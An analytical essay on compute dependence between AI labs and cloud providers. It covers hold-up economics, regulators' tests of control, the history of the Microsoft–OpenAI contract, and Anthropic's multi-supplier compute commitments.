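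Lock-in is strongest when the chip and the cloud come from the same company. When the FTC did its study, labs could use Google's and Amazon's chips only through those companies' clouds, so a lab that left the cloud also had to change chips. Google's chips, called TPUs, are now less tied to its cloud, since Anthropic leases TPU equipment from Broadcom.

Labs and providers can deepen the dependence by designing chips together, which the FTC found they planned to do. The lab gets chips that suit its models, but it is then likely to build future models that run best on those chips. The provider also gains a reason to keep the lab as a customer. At least one provider saw its partnership as a way to make sure a major developer didn't train only on a competitor's chips.

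There is little evidence on how long it takes a lab to move to another cloud provider. The FTC's example is OpenAI, which agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud. A note in OpenAI's public code suggests that the work was still going on 17 months later, but the note is about only one piece of code, which may have had low priority. AI tools now help labs' engineers work faster, so a move may require less engineering work than it used to. Delays may still do as much harm, because a lab can't move until the new provider has enough chips for it.

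### Exclusivity and commitments to spend

An exclusivity clause stops a lab from using other providers for some or all of its work. The FTC found that several partnerships restricted the lab's dealings with other cloud companies in some way. A right of first refusal is milder, because the lab must offer new work to its existing provider first but can go elsewhere if that provider declines. It can still discourage rival providers, who have less reason to reserve land and power for work they may not get.

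A right of first refusal also weakens a check on hold-up. Klein and colleagues argue that companies often keep their word because a customer they cheat will take its future business elsewhere. This threat should be strong in AI, where a lab's next order is often much bigger than its last, but it is weaker if the provider has first claim to that order.

Under a take-or-pay contract, the lab pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Providers have good reason to ask for this, since they have to order chips and start building long before the lab pays its first bill. The labs in the FTC's study similarly agreed to spend billions of dollars with their partners, sometimes over a set period. A lab that switches providers before it has used up its commitment may pay two providers for the same work.

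### Investment, credit and revenue shares

The partnerships required the labs to spend a large part of the providers' investment on the providers' own clouds, so the providers were in effect investing partly in computing credit. Suppose a provider buys $4 billion of a lab's shares, the lab spends the $4 billion on the provider's cloud, and the capacity costs the provider $2.5 billion to supply. If the provider would otherwise have had no customer for that capacity, it has paid $2.5 billion for $4 billion of shares. If it could have sold the capacity to someone else for $4 billion, the shares have cost it the full $4 billion. The provider therefore gains much more from the arrangement when it has idle machines than during a shortage.

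One company said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate deals that separate teams had negotiated. But the documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked, and one provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

Money that a lab must spend with one provider is worth less to it than money it can spend anywhere. But the labs also got discounts, some much larger than those providers advertise. The FTC couldn't tell whether other big customers had privately negotiated equally good prices.

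Some partners also shared revenue. According to press reports, this included revenue from the lab's own API, which lets other companies' software use its models directly. If the contract bases the payment on the lab's sales, moving to another cloud doesn't end it. The payment also leaves the lab with less money to buy computing power elsewhere.

### Technology, plans and customers

Several partnerships gave the provider access to some of the lab's core technology, sometimes with a right to test or sell it. Such access reduces what the provider would lose if the lab left. One provider described its partnership as a bridge until its own models became competitive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that Microsoft had the rights, people and computing power to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

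Technical knowledge also passes between the companies through staff. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and one respondent said the knowledge passed mainly through these employees.

Providers also learned a lot about the labs' business. One saw its partner's weekly revenue figures, and at least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. One provider called its partnership a "crystal ball" for predicting future infrastructure needs. This information could make hold-up easier. A provider that doesn't know the lab's cost of moving has to guess how far it can worsen the terms, and it loses the customer if it goes too far. Knowing the lab's finances and computing needs could let it get much closer to the $5 billion limit. The FTC doesn't describe a provider doing this. Its staff worried more that providers would use what they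 learned to build competing products, and one company's internal papers mentioned the risk that providers might clone their partners' research.

A provider can also gain power over a lab by selling access to its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do this on platforms that also offer their own models. Labs want their models on these platforms because companies that already use the cloud can easily start using them. But at least one contract effectively stopped a lab from releasing a new model through its own API before putting it on its partner's cloud, and from keeping substantially better models for its own service. A lab bound by such terms can't easily draw customers away from the provider's platform. It may lose some of them if it leaves, which adds to the cost of moving.

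### How each side can strengthen its hand

The table applies the equal-split model to some of these terms. It starts from the case where the lab would lose $5 billion by leaving and the provider would lose $3 billion as a result, then changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Lab's loss if it leaves | Provider's loss if the lab leaves | Shift in terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion to the provider |
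| Provider can re-let the site at once | $5 billion | $0 | $2.5 billion to the provider |
| Provider has a licence to the lab's models | $5 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion to the provider |
| Lab still owes $3 billion after leaving | $8 billion | $0 | $4 billion to the provider |
| Lab already runs on a second provider | $2 billion | $3 billion | $0.5 billion to the lab |

The second row may be closest to recent conditions. One provider in the FTC study wrote, when AI chips were scarce, that its risk was limited because it could sell the capacity to others or use it itself if its partner couldn't pay. It would have more to lose in a glut, or if it had designed the site so closely around one lab that other tenants would struggle to use it.

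Long contracts protect the lab from price rises and protect the provider's investment. But on anything the contract doesn't specify, such as how quickly the provider fixes faults, the lab bargains from the weaker position shown in the fourth row, because it has to go on paying even if it leaves. The lab can sue if the provider breaks the contract, but Klein and colleagues note that the threat of delay during a lawsuit can itself be an effective bargaining tool.

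In the example, a second supplier improves the lab's position by $1.5 billion, from a $1 billion disadvantage to a $0.5 billion advantage. The lab should therefore be willing to pay up to $1.5 billion to keep its software working on both providers' machines, even if it never moves. Doing this costs money because the lab's engineers have to maintain and test two versions of the same systems. The second supplier also needs spare capacity, because the lab can't credibly threaten to move if all that supplier's machines are busy.

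An investment stake gives the provider a reason to demand less from the lab. If the provider owns a quarter of the lab and the lab leaves, the provider loses its own $3 billion plus a quarter of the lab's $5 billion, or $4.25 billion in all. The lab's other owners lose the remaining $3.75 billion. The provider has slightly more to lose than they do, so the equal split moves the terms about $0.3 billion towards the lab.

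A provider's stake in a lab usually comes with other forms of influence. At least one partnership gave the provider advance notice of important decisions, and the FTC suggests that a lab may have to stay on its investor's cloud to get its next round of funding. A provider may also gain more from protecting its own competing products than it loses on its shares in the lab.

### Control, influence and reliance

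A provider can have a great deal of bargaining power over a lab without controlling it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has had to distinguish the two, because it can review a partnership only if one company has gained control or influence over another. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out the CMA's tests, which concern a company's policy, meaning its strategic direction and how it behaves in the market.

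The table states the tests plainly and adds ordinary reliance. The last column uses the hypothetical example of a lab that wants to sell its models through a rival cloud.

| Relationship | Test | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Formal control | Does the provider have enough votes to decide the lab's policy? | The provider can vote it down. |
| Control in practice | Can the provider determine the lab's policy without those votes? | The provider decides, whatever the lab's managers want. |
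| Influence | Can the provider affect the lab's policy significantly without determining it? | The lab may change or delay the plan to keep the provider happy, but can go ahead. |
| Commercial reliance | Does the lab need the service, while the provider has no real means of swaying its policy? | The lab goes ahead and keeps paying its bills. |

The CMA accepts that there is no clear line between influence and control in practice, so it looks at how the companies behave as well as at their contracts. It found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it, partly because OpenAI had sometimes acted against Microsoft's interests.

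A cloud provider can influence a lab without owning shares in it. According to *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, what matters is whether the arrangement lets one company influence the other's key commercial decisions, for example by making the other company economically dependent. The CMA considers this more likely if the lab has to buy all its computing power from one provider.

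MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* criticizes this test as so vague and broad that it casts suspicion on almost any investment by a large technology company in an AI developer. The worry is reasonable, since nearly every independent lab depends on others for computing power.

The hold-up model can make the test more precise. If moving would cost a lab $5 billion, the lab will give up a product worth $1 billion to it when the provider insists and the lab has no better way to resist. The provider has then used the lab's dependence to change the lab's policy. If moving would cost only $100 million, the lab would refuse, and the same contract would amount to ordinary reliance. Regulators could therefore ask how much the lab's departure would cost each of them, and whether the provider has ever asked for anything besides payment.

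## What did reliance on Microsoft mean for OpenAI?

Microsoft got more from OpenAI than payment for computing power. In 2019 it obtained the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. In November 2023 its executives helped vet OpenAI's new directors.

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning its nonprofit mission. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents, many of them from the case. Musk's lawyers chose exhibits that supported his claims, and OpenAI responded by publishing its own selection. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict did not settle what the documents prove.

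### Why donations were not enough

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, and Amazon supplied it with $50 million of computing for $10 million. When that contract came up for renewal in 2016, Altman negotiated a donation of $50 million of computing over three years from Microsoft, which runs the Azure cloud platform. Microsoft's slides from the time list the benefits as publicity and a chance to win a well-known customer from Amazon.

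The founders' view of compute changed quickly. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote to Musk that big clusters helped but mattered less than ideas from top people. By June 2017 OpenAI was training programs to play the video game Dota 2, and Sutskever wrote that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A month later he and his colleagues wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. They guessed that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000. They thought hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, but that AGI might take less than $10 billion in total. OpenAI (2024) published these emails.

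Donors could have paid for the 5,000 GPUs, which would have cost about $18 million over the first year. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to Fortune (2024). But $10 billion was more than 70 times that total. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that he had found some appetite for donations and a very large one for investment. That December, Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

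OpenAI's founders were right to expect a huge computing bill. In 2024 alone, the company spent about $5 billion on research compute, half of what the founders had expected the whole project to need for hardware.

Compute wasn't their only reason for wanting a company, though. In his diary for September 2017, quoted by Fortune (2026), Brockman asked what would "take me to $1B" and described a chance to get away from Musk, who was demanding control of the new company. Brockman and Sutskever also admitted to Musk that they had let the prospect of financial returns drive their decisions. The need for compute explains why OpenAI had to raise outside money, but not every choice about ownership.

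### Microsoft's first billion

Before 2019 OpenAI moved between clouds fairly easily. It left Amazon for Microsoft in 2016, then went to Google for the Dota project because Microsoft turned it down. Musk had asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips, but Microsoft cloud executive Jason Zander replied internally that the cost made the request a "non-starter". In December 2018 Altman was arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google back to Microsoft.

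Microsoft's managers disliked being so easy to replace. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained in early 2018 that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Several executives doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough, but they worried that it would leave for Amazon and criticise Azure. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) also focuses on this fear.

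Scott changed his mind after comparing Google's ability to train models with Microsoft's. In June 2019 he told Nadella and Bill Gates that the comparison had made him very worried. Gates preferred to build the technology in-house, but Nadella and Scott decided that OpenAI's work on large language models was the better bet.

OpenAI had already set up a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit to take investment while limiting what investors could earn. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option on a second billion. In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology.

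The cap did little to discourage Microsoft. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, pointed out that the cap was larger than the value of 90% of public companies, and that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from its shares in OpenAI. Microsoft therefore expected to gain most from OpenAI's future spending on compute.

The contract also gave investors a say over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. A majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution, had to approve them. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of these decisions. It had no seat or vote on the board, but this clause became very important six years later.

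### Growing investment and a sales target

Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. During the 2021 talks, Altman told Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

Mira Murati, then in charge of applied AI and partnerships at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most often in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI had to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment. OpenAI expanded its sales team and built up its business with large companies.

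This is the clearest documented case of Microsoft changing what OpenAI worked on. Murati's account is partly second-hand, since she was reporting what Altman said about Microsoft, and he may have overstated Microsoft's demands if he wanted more sales himself. But she gave it under oath, and it agrees with Altman's 2021 email.

ChatGPT then made the shortage of compute obvious. In January 2023 Altman told Nadella that OpenAI was at its capacity limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

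### The AGI clause

Under the terms in force until October 2025, Microsoft would have lost access to later models if OpenAI's board had declared that it had created AGI. This unusual clause reserved the most powerful technology for the nonprofit's mission and limited commercial investors to earlier technology.

The AGI clause also put both sides in an awkward position. Microsoft's investment became riskier as OpenAI got closer to AGI, because OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had been reached and deny Microsoft the technology it had paid for. That gave OpenAI bargaining power. But OpenAI ran on Microsoft's machines, and a declaration would have removed much of Microsoft's reason to keep adding them, just when a board that believed it had AGI would have needed more compute than ever. The clause became harder to use as OpenAI's dependence on Azure grew.

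OpenAI had not declared AGI when the companies rewrote the clause. Under the October 2025 agreement, as summarised by Microsoft (2025), an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 whatever the panel found, and would include models made after AGI. Reaching AGI would still end the revenue share, Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through an API, and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods (which would end in 2030 at the latest).

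Six months later the companies weakened the link further. Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). For anyone who expects AGI in 2028, this is a real concession by OpenAI, which would have to keep paying afterwards, up to the cap.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board didn't consult Microsoft. Murati, by now chief technology officer and the board's choice as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. By that night Brockman, Jakub Pachocki and a handful of other researchers had resigned, and many more employees were saying they would follow.

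By Saturday evening, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who came with him. On Sunday night Nadella made the offer public. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and replace the OpenAI shares they would lose. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back, with a mostly new board.

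The directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive, but the dismissal lasted only four days. Most of the pressure on them came from staff, who had started to resign before Microsoft offered them anything. Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave much more credible. People who quit a frontier lab normally lose their unvested shares and their access to the models they have built and the machines that run them. Microsoft could replace the shares and had the chips, and Nadella said that year that it had the rights to carry on without OpenAI. Very few other companies had enough compute to make a similar offer, and none of them had those rights.

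It is unclear how much of this was due to compute. The $25 billion was for people, and a rich company with no data centres could also have paid it, though the researchers would have had little computing power to work with. GeekWire describes no threat by Microsoft to cut off OpenAI's computing. Nadella seems to have been frightened as well. According to Courthouse News, he testified that he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a rival or joining Google or Musk's xAI, and had tried to reassure customers that their services would continue. He called hiring the team a choice "in a world of bad choices".

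Microsoft's role in choosing the new board is better evidence of its influence. On the Tuesday, Altman texted Nadella and Scott about candidates. Nadella said no to one, and Scott replied "strong strong no" to another. GeekWire calls this a shadow veto. It was odd for Altman to seek their approval, because the board had dismissed him and the new directors would oversee the investigation into his dismissal.

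Microsoft didn't get everything it wanted, though. Smith thought it "too risky" to leave Altman's future to the economist Larry Summers, whom he considered mercurial. Altman said he would accept Summers and asked whether the others could too, and Summers joined the board. The court documents omit the names of the unsuccessful candidates, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft's objections kept them off the board.

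The episode fits the conclusion of Britain's competition regulator that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it. A company in control would have known about the firing beforehand. Nadella had boasted in a podcast that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them", but he testified that he was talking about technology.

### Safety and release decisions

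GeekWire's account describes no instance of Microsoft overruling a safety decision at OpenAI. This is only weak evidence that Microsoft never did so. Musk's lawyers would have had some reason to raise such an incident, but they were mainly trying to prove that OpenAI had betrayed a charity.

In 2024, Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported a former OpenAI researcher's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed that it had used an early version of the model. It could use the model because it had a licence, so the episode is better evidence about access to the technology than about ownership of the machines.

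The documents show Microsoft encouraging OpenAI on the timing of releases more than instructing it. In January 2023 Nadella asked when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella replied that sooner was better. After a delay for legal reasons, the paid version came out on 1 February, roughly when Altman had already planned. Two of OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's original launch from social media.

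The contract probably affected releases more than any conversation did. The October 2025 announcement lists several things that OpenAI "can now" do, such as developing some products jointly with other companies and giving US national security customers API access on any cloud. OpenAI also became free to release open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) that meet certain capability criteria. This suggests that the earlier contracts had forbidden these things or left them in doubt. A rule against releasing open weights might make the world safer, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, but it meant that a commercial partner had a say in the decision.

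### Why one supplier was no longer enough

OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts. The relationship became tense as OpenAI's needs outgrew what Microsoft could provide, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Microsoft also had to serve Azure's other customers and run its own products. In October 2025, its executives still expected the cloud business to be short of capacity until after June 2026 (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings*).

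A provider that builds for one loss-making customer bears much of the cost if the forecasts are wrong, so it has good reason to be careful. Zander had made nearly the same argument in 2017, when he said he would not "take a complete bath" to win OpenAI's business. From OpenAI's side, each month of caution gave Google time to pull further ahead. Exclusivity made the disagreement much worse because OpenAI couldn't buy from a provider willing to take more risk.

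Under the 2019 contract, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to change its corporate structure in 2025. It wanted to replace the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, an ordinary company with a public mission. A large investment that OpenAI needed, led by the Japanese company SoftBank, depended on completing the change by the end of the year.

This was close to a textbook hold-up, because OpenAI had a deadline, a great deal of money at stake and no way around the veto. The negotiations took nearly a year. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Microsoft ended up with a 32.5% stake, which new investment diluted to about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion.

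It is difficult to tell how much of that Microsoft got because of its veto. Its earlier entitlement was hard to value, since it was a capped share of profits that didn't exist yet, and two competent banks' valuations of the whole company differed by at least a factor of two. Microsoft also made concessions, so it evidently did not have all the power.

### How the contract changed

The table compares the main terms. The first column describes the arrangement that began in 2019, which the companies loosened somewhat before replacing it.

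| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may supply OpenAI's compute | Azure only at first; later Microsoft had a right of first refusal | Anyone, but OpenAI must buy a further $250 billion of Azure services | Anyone; Microsoft remains the "primary" cloud partner |
| Where customers can use OpenAI's models | API only on Azure | API mostly still only on Azure, other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but new products normally reach Azure first |
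| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, until AGI | Exclusive until AGI, then continuing to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Revenue share paid by OpenAI | Until AGI | Until experts verify AGI, with payments spread over a longer time | To 2030, with a cap on the total |
| Revenue share paid by Microsoft | Yes | Yes | None |

Press reports put OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 at $16.3 billion. At that rate, its $250 billion commitment would last about 15 years, so OpenAI must grow very fast to use what it has promised to buy. In exchange for the commitment, Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new business first.

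The October deal lasted six months. In February 2026 Amazon promised to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which made Microsoft unhappy. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft's alliance fractures as cloud exclusivity deal ends* suggests that the new agreement in April prevented a legal fight between Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI had also begun to lose customers because of exclusivity. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst quoted by CIO Dive, said that OpenAI couldn't risk staying on one cloud while Anthropic was selling Claude on several.

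OpenAI got the permission it most needed, to sell all its products through any cloud, and a limit on what it owes Microsoft. It gave up its share of Microsoft's revenue from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It will still pay Microsoft a percentage, reportedly 20%, of its revenue from sales through other clouds.

### OpenAI's other suppliers

"Three years ago, we relied on a single compute provider," Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026. The list had become long by then, and included suppliers that OpenAI signed before its contract with Microsoft allowed full freedom:

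- Oracle, which with SoftBank is a partner in Stargate, a data-centre project that the companies value at $500 billion. Oracle already owned some of the machines that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.
- CoreWeave, which also owned part of that fleet.
- Amazon, which signed a seven-year contract worth $38 billion six days after the October agreement closed. That is about $5.4 billion a year.
- Google, one of OpenAI's main rivals, whose cloud deal with OpenAI was in place before April 2026, as Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes.
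- AMD, which competes with Nvidia. OpenAI's lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell describe a partnership to install six gigawatts of its chips, about three times the capacity of OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

OpenAI also plans to use chips of its own design. In October 2025 it and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, announced a plan to install 10 gigawatts of them. Microsoft's April 2026 announcement also mentions joint work on new chips. In 2017, before the partnership, the founders discussed merging with the chip company Cerebras, hoping that exclusive access to better hardware would put them far ahead of Google.

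OpenAI may not be able to pay for everything it has announced. According to Tom's Hardware, it has cut its planned spending on compute from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion by 2030, and even the smaller plan assumes annual revenue of $280 billion by then. In April 2026 its sales were running at about $24 billion a year. If OpenAI spends $600 billion and uses its whole Azure commitment by 2030, Microsoft will receive about 42% of the total. Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's only supplier, but it is likely to remain the largest for some time.

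### Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI

Nadella worried that Microsoft might instead come to depend on OpenAI. In April 2022, while preparing the $10 billion investment, he wrote in an email that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. IBM had sold the personal computers on which Microsoft's software first became dominant, then lost control of the business to Microsoft. GeekWire reports that, at the trial, Nadella called the decision to invest a "one-way door". According to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’*, Microsoft had projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion.

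Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7% of the $331.8 billion in total revenue shown in its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). In the following quarter it received $10 billion from OpenAI, almost 11% of revenue, according to Infobae. These figures combine the revenue share with payments for cloud services, and Microsoft doesn't publish the split. If OpenAI's sales were about $24 billion over the year and it paid Microsoft 20% of them, the revenue share would have been roughly $5 billion and cloud services the other $19 billion.

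Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI looks greater in AI sales alone. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* puts OpenAI at about 70% of those sales, which implies that all other customers brought in only about $10 billion. OpenAI also accounted for about 45%, or $281 billion, of the $625 billion of signed but undelivered business that Microsoft reported at the end of 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*. Most of OpenAI's share is presumably its new Azure commitment.

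Newsquawk raises the worry that Microsoft is partly financing its own sales by investing in its customer. It is, but its investment now covers little of the total. Between 2019 and June 2026, Microsoft paid OpenAI $11.9 billion of its promised investment, about half of what it received from OpenAI in the last year alone. OpenAI's customers and other investors must be paying for most of the rest. A more serious worry is that those investors may stop paying, because OpenAI has promised to spend far more than its income. It owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June.

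While Azure is short of capacity, Microsoft could rent many of the same machines to other customers, so it would lose less than 70% of its AI sales if OpenAI left.

Microsoft has been reducing its exposure to OpenAI. The October 2025 agreement left it free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which suggests earlier terms had restricted this. Models it built with OpenAI's technology before anyone declared AGI would be subject to compute thresholds, which the companies set well above the size of the leading systems of the time. In June 2026 it launched its own frontier models (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). It also invested $5 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) reports that this stake gained $3.2 billion in a single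 quarter.

Microsoft's share of OpenAI had fallen to 24% by September 2026. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models until 2032, but it now has to compete with other clouds to sell them.

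## Does using several providers, or owning the machines, make a lab independent?

OpenAI took almost seven years to move from one exclusive cloud provider to a free choice of suppliers. Anthropic had partnerships with both Amazon and Google by early 2024 and has since added many more suppliers. xAI built its own data centres, and Google DeepMind uses its parent company's. All of these labs need other parties' agreement to operate, but who must agree, and to what, varies by lab.

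### Anthropic's contracts

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. An amendment to its share-sale filing on 10 November put the total at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The table lists the largest contracts with named suppliers. The terms come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, except Google's minimum, which is the newer figure from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

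| Supplier | What it provides | Amount | Until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google's TPUs, on five-year leases | About $161 billion | Five years from each start | Only on default |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after first periods ending in January and March 2027 |
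| Amazon | Amazon's cloud, including Trainium | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $45 billion | 2033 | If Microsoft seriously breaks the contract, or for batches it hasn't delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $45 billion | 2033 | If Nscale misses delivery or availability targets, or seriously breaks the contract |
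| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41 billion | 2034 | If Lambda misses delivery milestones or seriously breaks the contract; most of it also if Lambda fails to secure the building |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments even if the chips sit idle. If it spends too little with Google, it "must pay Google the difference", according to a confidential draft for investors that Reuters saw in late September. The draft put the minimum at $111.1 billion for Google and $31.4 billion for Microsoft, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. About five weeks later, the minimum had risen by $10.2 billion for Google and $13.5 billion for Microsoft.

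About $214 billion of the total is subject to conditions such as financing, buildings and regulatory approval, or to rights to end the contract early. But the total leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for TPU capacity arriving between 2028 and 2031.

Anthropic has more suppliers than kinds of chip. Its contracts with Google and Broadcom both provide TPUs, and together they total about $282 billion, nearly a third of the $895 billion. Including the later TPU capacity, the share is about 40%. A serious flaw in one generation of Google's chips would therefore affect a large part of Anthropic's future fleet, whichever company it pays for them.

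Each contract also gives Anthropic either flexibility or secure access to computing power, but not both. Anthropic can easily end its contract with SpaceX, but SpaceX can end it on the same notice. Neither Anthropic nor Broadcom can cancel their leases unless the other defaults, so Anthropic has a firm claim on the chips but must keep paying for them.

### Running Claude on several kinds of chip

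Having several suppliers helps a lab only if it can move work between them. Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Its filing also lists AMD's GPUs, and the first capacity from a large AMD contract is due in 2027. Engineers have to adapt each new model to each kind of chip, for example by dividing it up differently, because the chips have different amounts of memory and are linked together differently.

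Anthropic uses its own software, which it calls an orchestration layer, to decide which job runs on which chips at which cloud. Forlini reports that Anthropic told investors this software took "years of significant investment to build", lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier.

In the same filing, Anthropic says that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Sending some customers' requests to a different chip that already runs Claude should be fairly easy, but leaving Amazon altogether would mean finding an enormous number of spare chips elsewhere while other labs are also trying to buy them.

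Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, with 40 from TPUs, 30 from Trainium and 30 from Nvidia GPUs. It uses 33 units to serve customers and 67 for training, research and other internal work, which is roughly how Anthropic divides its spending. If the Trainium supplier cuts it off, the lab loses 30 units however good its software is. But if every job can run on every chip, the lab could keep serving all its customers and cut its development work by 45%, from 67 units to 37. If the software that serves customers ran only on Trainium, the lab would lose nearly all its sales until its engineers had rewritten that software.

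This is the main thing that diversification buys. No supplier has the hold over all of Anthropic's compute that Microsoft once had over OpenAI's.

Using several providers protects a lab less when one site holds many of its chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, Amazon's Indiana campus held about 40% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025.

Buying four kinds of chip doesn't give Anthropic four separate supply chains either, because TSMC makes the most advanced circuits for all of them. Anthropic says that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand, and it doubts that new factories outside Taiwan will produce enough to reduce the risk much in the foreseeable future, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If TSMC falls behind, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD all have fewer chips to offer, so contracts with all four are little help.

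### Suppliers who are also rivals, sellers and shareholders

Anthropic describes the big cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", favour their own models, and learn things about its business that help them compete. Spreading its work among Amazon, Google and Microsoft makes it less exposed to each of them, but also gives three rivals some view of its plans.

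Anthropic has also come to depend on them more for sales. Sales of Claude through the three companies' clouds made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and June 2026, compared with 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculates that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar they took for Claude in 2025. The cost has probably risen since. Anthropic's fees to all its sales partners grew by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about a third of the $7.8 billion it earned through the clouds, although other partners received some of those fees. Even if Anthropic moved all its computing out of Amazon, it would still need Amazon to reach many of its customers.

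Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Google about $23 billion, but these stakes bring much less formal power than Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI did. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "strategic business partners" are the main holders of its Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. Google and Amazon are among the holders, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The shares generally become voting shares only when the partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Even ordinary voting shares would give a supplier little control, because a company of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a separate trust elects most of the board.

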